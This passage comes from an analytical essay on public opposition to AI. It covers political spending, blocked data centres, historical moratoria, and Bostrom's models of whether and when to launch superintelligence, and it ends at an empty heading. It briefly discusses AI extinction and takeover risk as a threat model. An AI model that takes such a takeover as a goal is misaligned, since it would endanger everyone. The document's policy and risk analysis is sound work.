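Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching, has no legal force, though the pope can use his moral authority to influence what voters and politicians want. In May 2025, Leo said that he took his name partly from Leo XIII, who defended workers during industrialisation, and that AI raised new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. A Catholic who shares those concerns could reasonably ask for better rules and a fairer distribution of the gains instead of a halt to AI development.

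### The money on each side

The best-funded campaign against strict AI rules is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

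Its main rival, Public First, wants binding safety rules for the leading AI companies. Neither side wanted to end AI, and the contest was partly between AI companies, since Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First.

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates were elected to Congress, while Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But many of the 41 were in safe seats and would have won without help. Gage finds that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

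Leading the Future won its most prominent victory in a Democratic primary in New York in June. It spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, an author of the state's AI safety law, who lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give the industry an ally. The fight angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman then backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million.

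Two groups of AI populists, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, claimed a perfect record because all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total was ten people. Nine were Republicans, and most of them might have lost anyway in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Those gains also help explain Public First's results, since the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost.

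Husted's defeat by Sherrod Brown shows how quickly the politics changed. Husted had championed data centres early on, then introduced a bill to make them pay for the extra electricity and water they need. Brown still called him "the face of data centers".

Money can be more useful for blocking a law than for winning an election. After the vote, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the network still has more than $20 million. But it seems to have limited influence even over the politicians it supports. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

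### How much construction opponents have stopped

The usual source for cancelled projects is Data Center Watch, a research group. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The group counted another 45 worth $68 billion in the second quarter. If no project appears twice, the six-month total is at least 120 projects worth about $198 billion.

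That is about 27 per cent of the $745 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. It is less than 7 per cent of the more than $3 trillion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web.

Neither percentage measures how much less the companies will build. The $3 trillion includes equipment, energy, leases lasting up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The $198 billion includes projects that will open late, some that developers will move, and perhaps some nobody would have financed. If half of the $198 billion were only delayed and the other half blocked, the blocked half would be about 3 per cent of the companies' commitments.

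The costs of two Wisconsin projects give a rough idea of how much electrical capacity $198 billion would buy. The one in Janesville would cost $10 billion per gigawatt. The one in Port Washington, which the developer Vantage planned for OpenAI and Oracle, would cost $15 billion for 3.5 gigawatts, or about $4.3 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, $198 billion would pay for between 20 and 46 gigawatts. Even the low figure is nearly three times the 7 gigawatts in the Hyperion agreement. Opposition on that scale would matter a great deal if the projects were firm plans, but many proposals are not, as the Texas queue shows.

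The value of blocked and delayed projects fell by almost half between the two quarters even though public hostility was rising, possibly because towns had started to pass moratoria before anyone applied to build. The figures don't include projects that developers never applied to build, so they could miss more of the effect of opposition as it grows.

The largest estimate of future losses comes from Goldman Sachs, which warned investors the morning after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. "Affect" could mean anything from a few months' delay to cancellation.

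None of this had visibly slowed progress in AI models by the time of METR's November results. But a large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, so one that opponents stopped last spring could not have been ready in time to train the models METR tested. Any slowdown from the cancellations should appear in 2027 or later.

### Power, chips and finance

Data center construction would have run into limits even without public opposition. In July 2026, up to half of the data center capacity due that year was at risk of delay, according to Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026). Local opposition probably explains only a small part of this, because most of those projects would have needed their permits before public opinion turned against data centers.

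The effect of blocking a site also depends on whether chips or sites with power are scarcer. Suppose companies have enough chips to fill 10 gigawatts of data centres and enough sites with power for 12. If opponents block 1 gigawatt, the companies can put the same chips in the remaining sites, with some inconvenience but no loss of computing. If opponents block 3 gigawatts, only 9 remain, and the companies lose 1 gigawatt of computing. Adding up blocked projects overstates the loss in both cases. Opposition could therefore have little effect for some time and then suddenly start to matter once the spare sites run out.

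Finance is harder to separate from opposition, because investors also react to election results. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell sharply after the vote because investors feared that Democratic victories would slow data-centre construction. The Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November. A company whose shares fall may find it harder to raise money for data centres even in places that welcome them, so a vote in Ohio could affect construction in Georgia.

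Investors' worries about how companies would finance their spending, and whether it would pay off, also contributed to the fall. Chip shares had already lost more than 10 per cent in October, before anyone had voted. Some of that drop may have been in anticipation of the result, but doubts about profits could have caused most of it.

### Whether the work has moved

Data-centre companies predict that places that reject them will lose business to competitors, as the woollen towns of the west of England did. The operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. Governing reports that after the Monterey Park vote, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said jobs and tax revenue would go to neighbouring areas or other states. Both have an interest in discouraging bans, and neither gave an example of a project that had moved.

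The best hint that projects are moving elsewhere comes from CoStar, which reports that some builders changed their investment strategies after Monterey Park's measure, as other cities considered similar ones. To confirm it, someone would have to check whether individual developers built similar capacity elsewhere soon after a refusal, and whether they had planned to build there anyway.

Moving data centres within the United States looks possible. Of the country's more than 20,000 counties and municipalities, more than 530 have restricted or banned data centres, though many others lack the power or land for them. Some places want them. A community in south Georgia that lost its largest employer and 70 per cent of its tax base is trying to attract one, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). Local leaders in Port Washington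 wrote a special zoning code to attract data centres. The campus planned there would use more than four times as much power as the one in Janesville, so one willing town could make up for several refusals.

There is better evidence that companies are changing how they power data centres. The Texas pause covers only projects that want to connect to the main grid, so a developer with its own power plant can avoid it. Tom's Hardware attributes the growth of on-site power partly to public anger over electricity bills and partly to how much power the companies need. Much of this on-site power comes from gas. Musk's Colossus 2 data centre drew criticism for running 59 gas turbines without permits, and Amazon has permission to emit 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year from its own plant. People who object to higher bills may therefore face more air pollution instead.

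Claims that opposition will send AI work abroad are still predictions. President Trump has warned that state regulation will help China catch up, but a company that can't build in Ohio can move to Georgia or Texas more easily than to another country. A nationwide moratorium would make the warning more plausible because it would rule out other states too. Some also fear that work will shift to the military. This could happen because towns generally can't apply their zoning rules to federal land, but showing that it is happening would require finding projects that moved to such land because a town had refused them.

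Opposition may also change which companies control AI. National Law Review notes early signs that data centres with permits and power are becoming more valuable, because new limits protect them from competition. The owners of existing sites can charge higher rents, and companies with plenty of capacity gain an advantage over those that still need to build. Opposition could therefore concentrate control of AI further, even though some people oppose data centres because they think too few companies control it already.

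## Whether a halt to AI could become permanent

Opposition to AI has so far delayed some projects and perhaps moved others. Nick Bostrom has raised the possibility that it could end AI development permanently. In a 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, he said AI was more dangerous than most people had realised and that concern about it should still rise slightly. But he had begun to worry that the concern would go too far and leave the world in a "permafrost", in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than it had been a year earlier.

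His worry rested mainly on how fast attitudes were changing. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he said that if they kept changing at the same rate for a few more years, the result would be something close to a permanent ban. Three years later, two-thirds of American voters say that AI will do society more harm than good, but this hostility has not yet produced a ban, and the companies are still training stronger models.

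### Why never building superintelligence might be a catastrophe

As Bostrom uses the term, an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction, but the loss has to be permanent. A surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow might count, but a collapse from which people recovered after a thousand years would not. He told UnHerd that every path to a really great future eventually passes through superintelligence. If he is right, never building it would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, although he did not call it one in the interview. Someone who thinks people could flourish for millions of years without superintelligence can accept his definition and reject the conclusion.

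Some of the people most afraid of AI also think a permanent halt would be terrible. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote in 2022 that MIRI's leaders thought never building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be the worst catastrophe in history and would destroy nearly all of the future's value. AGI is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. Bensinger still considers society far more likely to worry too little about AI than too much. Mowshowitz calls a permanent ban tragic, but much less so than everyone dying. To avoid such a ban, he would accept an extinction risk of more than 2 per cent, but far less than 50 per cent.

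These answers imply very different views of how bad a permanent ban would be. Suppose a good future with superintelligence is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Someone who would accept at most a 20 per cent risk of extinction to escape a permanent ban values life under the ban at 80, because an 80 per cent chance of 100 is worth 80 on average. If a ban destroys nearly all of the future's value, life under it might be worth only 5, and even a 90 per cent risk of extinction would be worth taking if the only alternative were never to build AI. MIRI's leaders avoid that conclusion because they think humanity can build AI much later, so their position depends on a long ban eventually ending.

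### How a temporary pause could turn into a permanent one

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom describes how a moratorium that its supporters presented as brief could become a permanent ban. Governments might also keep extending it without deciding to make it permanent. Stigma makes this more likely, because if a mass movement against AI led to the moratorium, a politician who proposed lifting it would be defending something many voters consider shameful. Bostrom thinks the danger is smaller if officials adopt the moratorium for practical reasons.

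Governments might also postpone AI again and again because of hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Suppose a government counts the danger of launching a superintelligence as a harm of 60 on the day of launch, and expects a benefit of 100 a year later. It gives full weight to today, half weight to next year and a third to the year after. Launching today scores 50 − 60 = −10, so the government waits. Launching next year scores about 33 − 30 = +3, so it plans to launch then. But when next year arrives, the same calculation again gives −10, so it postpones again, and could do so for ever. A government that discounted at a constant rate would not keep postponing, because a launch that looked worthwhile a year ahead would still look worthwhile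 on the day.

Even people with consistent preferences could postpone AI indefinitely if the decision-makers always came from a group that gains by waiting. A healthy 50-year-old might prefer to wait twenty years for safer AI. At 70 she would want it soon, but by then other healthy 50-year-olds would be in charge, and they might also prefer to wait. This problem should shrink over time if safety research makes progress, because each new group would face a smaller danger and gain less from further delay. In Bostrom's timing model, the best delay is usually under ten years.

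Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. He is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

### How the risk depends on who imposes the pause

A pause is least likely to become permanent when a company that is ahead of its rivals uses some of its lead to work on safety. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, however much the public dislikes AI. It would also be short at present. Bostrom puts the lead at a few months and says it is unclear who holds it.

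A government moratorium could last longer, because it would bind every company in the country. But rivals abroad would keep working, and if they pulled ahead, the government would come under pressure to lift the moratorium. Bostrom also considers a rule that lets companies proceed once they meet safety standards. This would give the restriction a way to end, but he doubts that regulators could write the standards precisely enough.

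A halt is most likely to become permanent if it takes the form of an international prohibition, especially one that is strictly enforced, because nobody can then develop AI anywhere and no rival creates pressure to end the ban. A loosely enforced ban is less likely to last, but it lets work continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom sees fewer such risks in a limited agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

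A halt to AI could become permanent even if the treaty imposing it had an end date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and then left. An AI treaty could also become permanent without binding every country. It would not then prevent superintelligence forever, since one country outside the treaty would be enough to build it.

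### Other ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause in AI, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and the last is that the pause could become permanent. Some of the others would damage the credibility of people who warn about AI. If a pause comes too early, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If campaigners demand a pause that never happens and no disaster follows, people may ignore their next warning.

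A pause could also drive developers underground or to less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security would push AI development into the military, where it would be less open and more focused on destructive uses. Countries that had agreed to stop might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Even arguing for a pause could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race.

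While it lasted, a pause might add paperwork without reducing the danger, cause a recession that set people against each other, or require a powerful system of control. People would also live longer with the dangers of existing AI, without better systems to help. Campaigning for a pause could radicalise some supporters to the point of violence, and could lead AI companies to band together against it and sideline safety researchers.

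A pause could create an overhang. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that when it ended developers could train something far more capable without anyone having had practice with the models in between. Suppose the computing needed to train a given model halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁴ after seven years. The agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, so by then this model would fall under the limit unless somebody had lowered it. Bostrom warns that dangerous models might eventually run on ordinary consumer hardware, and no government could control them. That would be a bad way for a pause to end, but the pause would not have been permanent.

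Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these outcomes, and some of them are unlikely to occur together. For example, a global regime strong enough to become totalitarian would probably not let companies keep developing AI elsewhere. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research as a milder alternative to a pause. The list is more useful for designing a pause than for arguing against all pauses.

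### Thiel on fear and world government

Peter Thiel expresses a similar fear in religious terms. In lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, he said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who argue for world government to stop science. Bostrom had warned against a permanent ban on AI almost two years earlier.

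Thiel's political argument, which doesn't depend on the theology, appeared in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. He said that old novels about the Antichrist never made clear how one man could take over the world, and that nuclear weapons supplied an explanation, because people who fear the destruction of everything will accept powers they would otherwise refuse. In his account, a world government would need extremely effective policing to stop anyone anywhere from building a dangerous technology, and for AI it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". No other state would remain to check its power or to take in people who wanted to leave. Thiel also argued that without growth, politics would turn into a nasty fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

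Thiel made the same connection in a 2025 *New York Times* interview, quoted by The New World, when he called one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks. Later that year, he and Sam Wolfe wrote *Voyages to the End of the World* for First Things. The essay ends with a Japanese comic in which a world government has ruled for eight centuries and suppresses the technology of an earlier age. In a second essay in 2026, they portrayed treaties, harmonised regulation and coordinated AI moratoriums as the groundwork for such a ruler.

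Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, points out that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses, which include the surveillance company Palantir. This resemblance is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it does not refute the argument.

A better objection is that eighty years of fear of nuclear war have not produced a world state, and Thiel would have to explain why fear of AI would. First Things recounts that a 1946 propaganda film offered the choice of "One World or None", and that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, agreed that lasting peace required world government. The Cold War pushed the idea aside, and President Kennedy revived it in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Countries have since agreed to treaties and inspections, but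 they remain separate states, and nine of them have nuclear weapons.

A ban on superintelligence could be enforced without monitoring every keystroke, at least with today's hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares published a model agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the draft, inspectors would monitor groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a processor that AI companies use in large numbers. Very few individuals own that many. But the draft would also restrict research and deny powerful AI chips to countries that refused to join. This is much less than a world government, though Thiel could fairly say that it would leave few places out of reach. If people could one day train dangerous models on home computers, enforcement would have to become far more intrusive or fail.

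### Whether a ban could hold

Although their draft treaty would have no end date, Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the halt to be permanent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. The treaty's preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". Bostrom notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the eventual transition to superintelligence.

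A treaty without an end date can still end, because governments can amend it or leave. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, a new international agency would decide when conditions had changed enough to end the halt. Its 15-seat executive council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This agency would be quite close to the body with wide discretion that worries Bostrom.

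Competition between countries is the main reason to expect such a ban to fail. Mowshowitz thinks it would be incredibly hard both to get everyone to pause and to keep the pause going indefinitely. He puts the chance that humanity never builds AGI at 1 to 10 per cent, assuming building it is not too difficult technically and civilisation survives for at least a few more decades.

A ban on AI would in effect be permanent if civilisation destroyed itself by other means before the ban ended. Suppose the ban has a fixed 2 per cent chance of ending each year, and civilisation has a separate 0.1 per cent chance of destroying itself. The odds are then 20 to 1 that the ban ends first. The odds would be even if the ban's annual chance of ending were also 0.1 per cent, but few political arrangements are that stable. A ban with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year has only about a 13 per cent chance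 of lasting a century.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, disputes the opposite idea, that nobody can prevent progress. She objects that the word "progress" equates more technology with a better world, which is the point in dispute. She adds that if machines destroyed humanity, that would prevent progress too. She also thinks the claim is false. She notes that American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide from the bacteria. Countries have hardly pursued the genetic modification of people, although it might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement prevents it. If the claim is only that nobody can stop a technology completely, Grace replies that slowing it a lot would usually be enough.

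Grace's examples are good evidence that people can hold back a useful technology for decades. AI would be harder to restrain than most of those technologies, because it promises large profits and military power, and because a single country could undo everyone else's restraint. But Grace argues that a slowdown is possible, which can be true even if a permanent ban is very unlikely.

### How long past restraints lasted

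In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because they feared that someone might create a dangerous microbe. No law backed the request, but scientists largely respected it. The moratorium lasted seven months, until about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with precautions that depended on the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health made safety rules a condition of its funding the following year, then relaxed them as the feared accidents failed to happen. The moratorium was short largely because the scientists who had called for it wanted to resume their work, and had asked from the start for a meeting to decide how.

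Public fear led to a second halt, which also ended. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, suspended the riskier experiments. The council lifted the suspension about seven months later, after a committee of local citizens studied the dangers and recommended going ahead with safeguards.

The restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Dozens of countries prohibited it after Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby in nearly thirty years. Stigma helps to explain this, as Bostrom would expect, but there has also been little reason to clone people. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so cloning a person would be very dangerous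 for the child, and no army or large industry needs clones. Stigma would be less effective against a technology that promised as much money and power as AI.

The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted for decades, although airlines and passengers had something to gain from ending it. The United States introduced it for civil aircraft in 1973 because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The ban was easy to enforce because airliners are easy to track. Concorde flew across the Atlantic until 2003, but its fuel costs were high, it could not fly at full speed across America, and no manufacturer built a successor. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so companies had less reason to design a quiet supersonic aircraft. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. President Trump ordered regulators to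 repeal the ban that June.

A limit on the computing used to train AI could similarly go on blocking powerful systems after someone had learned to make them safe, because computing is only a rough proxy for danger, as speed was for noise. The draft treaty would allow its agency to change the limits. But American regulators kept the speed limit for half a century even though they had the power to replace it with a noise limit.

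## What delay costs people alive now and future generations

Even a temporary halt to AI would lead to deaths if AI could have cured people in the meantime. On the person-affecting view, which counts only people alive today, those deaths are the main harm of delay. The impersonal view also counts the loss of people who might have existed if advanced technology had arrived sooner. It favours caution even though there could be a huge number of these people, and the case for speed is much stronger on the person-affecting view.

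### The cost of settling space later

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many future lives humanity gives up by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If each person lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for each second.

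His other estimate is far higher because it assumes that computers could simulate human minds. A planet-sized computer powered by a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. One such computer at every star could run 10³⁸ minds, so each second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Bostrom's argument requires only that both estimates be huge.

Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, even to a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible and might therefore put speed first. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose people could live among the stars for a billion years. Starting ten million years late would lose 1 per cent of that future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years, or more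 if the future lasts longer. A ten-year delay would be justified if it raised the chance of survival by just one in a hundred million.

This result holds only if well-being in the distant future counts about as much as well-being today. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, each year of delay would reduce the future's value by about 1 per cent, so a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would be worth about one year of delay instead of ten million. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting, because a person's suffering is just as bad if it happens later.

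*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, raises two other objections. One is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, when experts can't agree what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty. Extinction is unusual because we can be confident that its effects would last. But nobody can tell whether a ten-year delay would raise the chance of survival by one in a hundred million or lower it by the same amount. Bostrom calculates how much a reduction in risk is worth, but his arithmetic doesn't show that delay would reduce risk.

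The other objection applies only to AI, because an AI that killed everyone could settle the stars itself, whereas an asteroid might leave nobody to do so. On this view, AI threatens only the eight billion people alive today, so Bostrom's 10²³ future lives don't belong in the calculation. This would be a good reply if an AI civilisation were certain to be as valuable as a human one, but the AIs might not be conscious, or might fill the galaxy with something worthless. The essay dismisses the doubt about consciousness as a confusion, but its conclusion needs more confidence than anyone can have. If there were even a 1 per cent chance of a worthless AI civilisation, lowering the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years.

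### Whether speeding everything up has lasting value

Bostrom's calculation assumes that a delay makes the future start later but doesn't change when it ends. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers what happens if the end moves too. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, including science, the economy, institutions and moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been.

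Suppose humanity has five years left. Quality of life is 10 in the first year and rises by 1 each year, for a total of 60. Now suppose a burst of progress lets people skip the year at 10 and start at 11. If an asteroid will end history on a fixed date, they also get an extra year at 15, and the total rises to 65. But if humanity was going to destroy itself with a technology discovered at the end of the fifth year, it now discovers that technology a year earlier. People get only 11, 12, 13 and 14, for a total of 50, which is the original 60 without the year at 10.

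General progress could therefore be good or bad, depending on what eventually ends humanity. The death of the sun or a supervolcano would come on the same date however fast we invent things, but faster progress would probably bring a nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources sooner. Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem because progress usually continues forever in their models, so speeding it up always makes better years arrive earlier.

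He isn't arguing that progress is bad, and he mentions one way that speeding it up could still be good. Suppose humanity's last years will be ten times as good as the present ones. Advancing progress by a year then gains nine times the value of a present year if the end date is fixed, and loses the value of one present year if the end comes a year earlier as a result. Faster progress is therefore good on average if the chance of a fixed end date is above 10 per cent. Natural disasters are very unlikely to wipe us out soon, so the chance of a fixed end date is roughly the chance that humanity survives its own inventions and habits. Many people would put that well above 10 per cent. They could still favour faster progress, provided that it doesn't change the odds of survival, which is a separate question.

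An older longtermist argument reaches a similar conclusion. If the world of 1800 had suddenly gained everything the world of 1900 had, people in the nineteenth century would have lived much better. After that, the same events would have happened a hundred years earlier. Once growth reached the physical limits that Daniel described, people would be no richer than they would have been without the head start.

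A head start could have lasting value if it let people prevent a disaster due on a fixed date, such as an asteroid impact. Ord cites fossil evidence that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so reaching full protection a century early would improve the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. By the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, even that gain could be worth up to a million years of delay. But a century's head start could easily raise or lower the risk from dangerous technologies by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

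None of this weakens the case against permanent stagnation. Ord accepts that progress may be better than stasis, and that if progress is fragile, people may need to protect it. Crawford, who thinks it is fragile, can therefore accept Ord's argument and still worry about opposition to technology, but he would have to give up the claim that getting everything sooner is always better.

### Where the 97 per cent figure comes from

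In 2003 Bostrom had already noticed that the person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody alive will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which is terrible but comparable with the harm from poverty and disease. If some of them might live that long, speed matters as well as safety, because they need medical progress to arrive before they die.

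Bostrom quantifies this trade-off in his 2026 paper. The average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is just over 30. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, the average person would live another 1,400 years.

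Now suppose that launching superintelligence today has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, and that the only alternative is never to launch it. Launching raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent

Bostrom told a critic that it would be highly misleading to say the calculation makes a 97 per cent risk "acceptable", because it shows only when launching raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions. It leaves out both the option of waiting until the technology is safer and how people feel about gambling with their lives. The 97 per cent figure also depends on superintelligence making lives very long. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

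### How long to wait

Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die before the launch. Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most remaining years of life on average:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the best number of years to wait.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
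- m₀ is each person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 per cent.
- ln is the natural logarithm. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, then under the formula it is best to launch immediately when the initial risk is below about 19 per cent. For an initial risk of 20 per cent the best wait is about 0.7 years, and for 50 per cent it is 9.4 years.

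The 9.4-year wait ends when the risk has fallen from 50 to 19 per cent. Another year of safety work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and since each of them had an 81 per cent chance of surviving the launch, the loss is also about two points. Waiting any longer would therefore lower life expectancy, even though launching at that point still carries a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

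The best wait before launch is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, because too many people would die before waiting reduced the risk much. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, the best wait is about 1.7 years, because most of the risk is gone by then.

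### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The table applies Bostrom's equations to several cases. In all of them the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait if the risk starts at 20 per cent | Best wait if it starts at 50 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No discounting | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3 per cent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
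| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| No discounting, with today's actual death rate | 11 years | 20 years |

Discounting lengthens the best wait because most of the promised 1,400 years are far in the future, while an early death would be a loss now. But if life after the launch would be much better, impatience can also be a reason to launch early, which is why the best wait is shorter in the third row.

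With 3 per cent discounting, an immediate launch is never best if the initial risk is above about 34 per cent, even if life afterwards would be a million times as good. This is because a better life afterwards also makes it more important to survive the launch.

Bostrom uses "risk aversion" to mean that an extra ten years is worth more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would live for 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He bases the strength of this aversion on health economics studies, and accounting for it adds a year or two to the wait.

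The last row corrects an assumption that makes delay look too harmful. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so that the average person has 40 years left. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. Most people alive now will die in old age, decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a delay of a few years than the model implies.

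With the lower death rate, an immediate launch is best only if the initial risk is below about 6 per cent. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best wait roughly doubles, from 9.4 to 20 years. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait should be between those two figures. Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and this correction supports that advice.

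The best date also differs from person to person. A patient with about five years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 65 per cent, if safety improved at the same rate. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so if only length of life counts, she should wait until the risk stops falling. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and adds that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier, because old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose and less time to wait.

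### Moving fast and then pausing

In the formula, a year of safety work is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much more once they have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. In his more elaborate model, safety improves very quickly for the first weeks or months after the system is finished and fairly quickly for about another year. Progress then slows as researchers run out of easy problems.

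Suppose the risk is 10 per cent when developers finish the system, and a year of further work would halve it. Pausing for that year would gain five percentage points of safety. At Bostrom's death rate, deaths during the year would offset a little over two of those points, so the pause would be worthwhile. If researchers could then remove only a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, a second year would gain a quarter of a point and lose more than two, so the developers should launch after the first year.

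In some versions of the model, it is worth speeding up the earlier work to reach this productive period sooner. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop the capability quickly, then be ready to pause briefly before using it fully. The best pause often lasts months or a few years.

He also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is but can learn something from safety tests. In his example, a system with an 80 per cent risk passes a test one time in five, while a system with a 5 per cent risk passes 19 times out of 20. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance. This plan helps only if the people in charge are willing to postpone the launch after a failure.

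The advice to move quickly at first depends on safety work being much less productive before the system exists. If researchers need ten years to work out what to test, building the system early would leave them without good tests for it. There may also be less chance to pause later than the model assumes, since competitors could be only months behind. Bostrom recognises that a real pause could go wrong in many ways and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

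### Objections to the model

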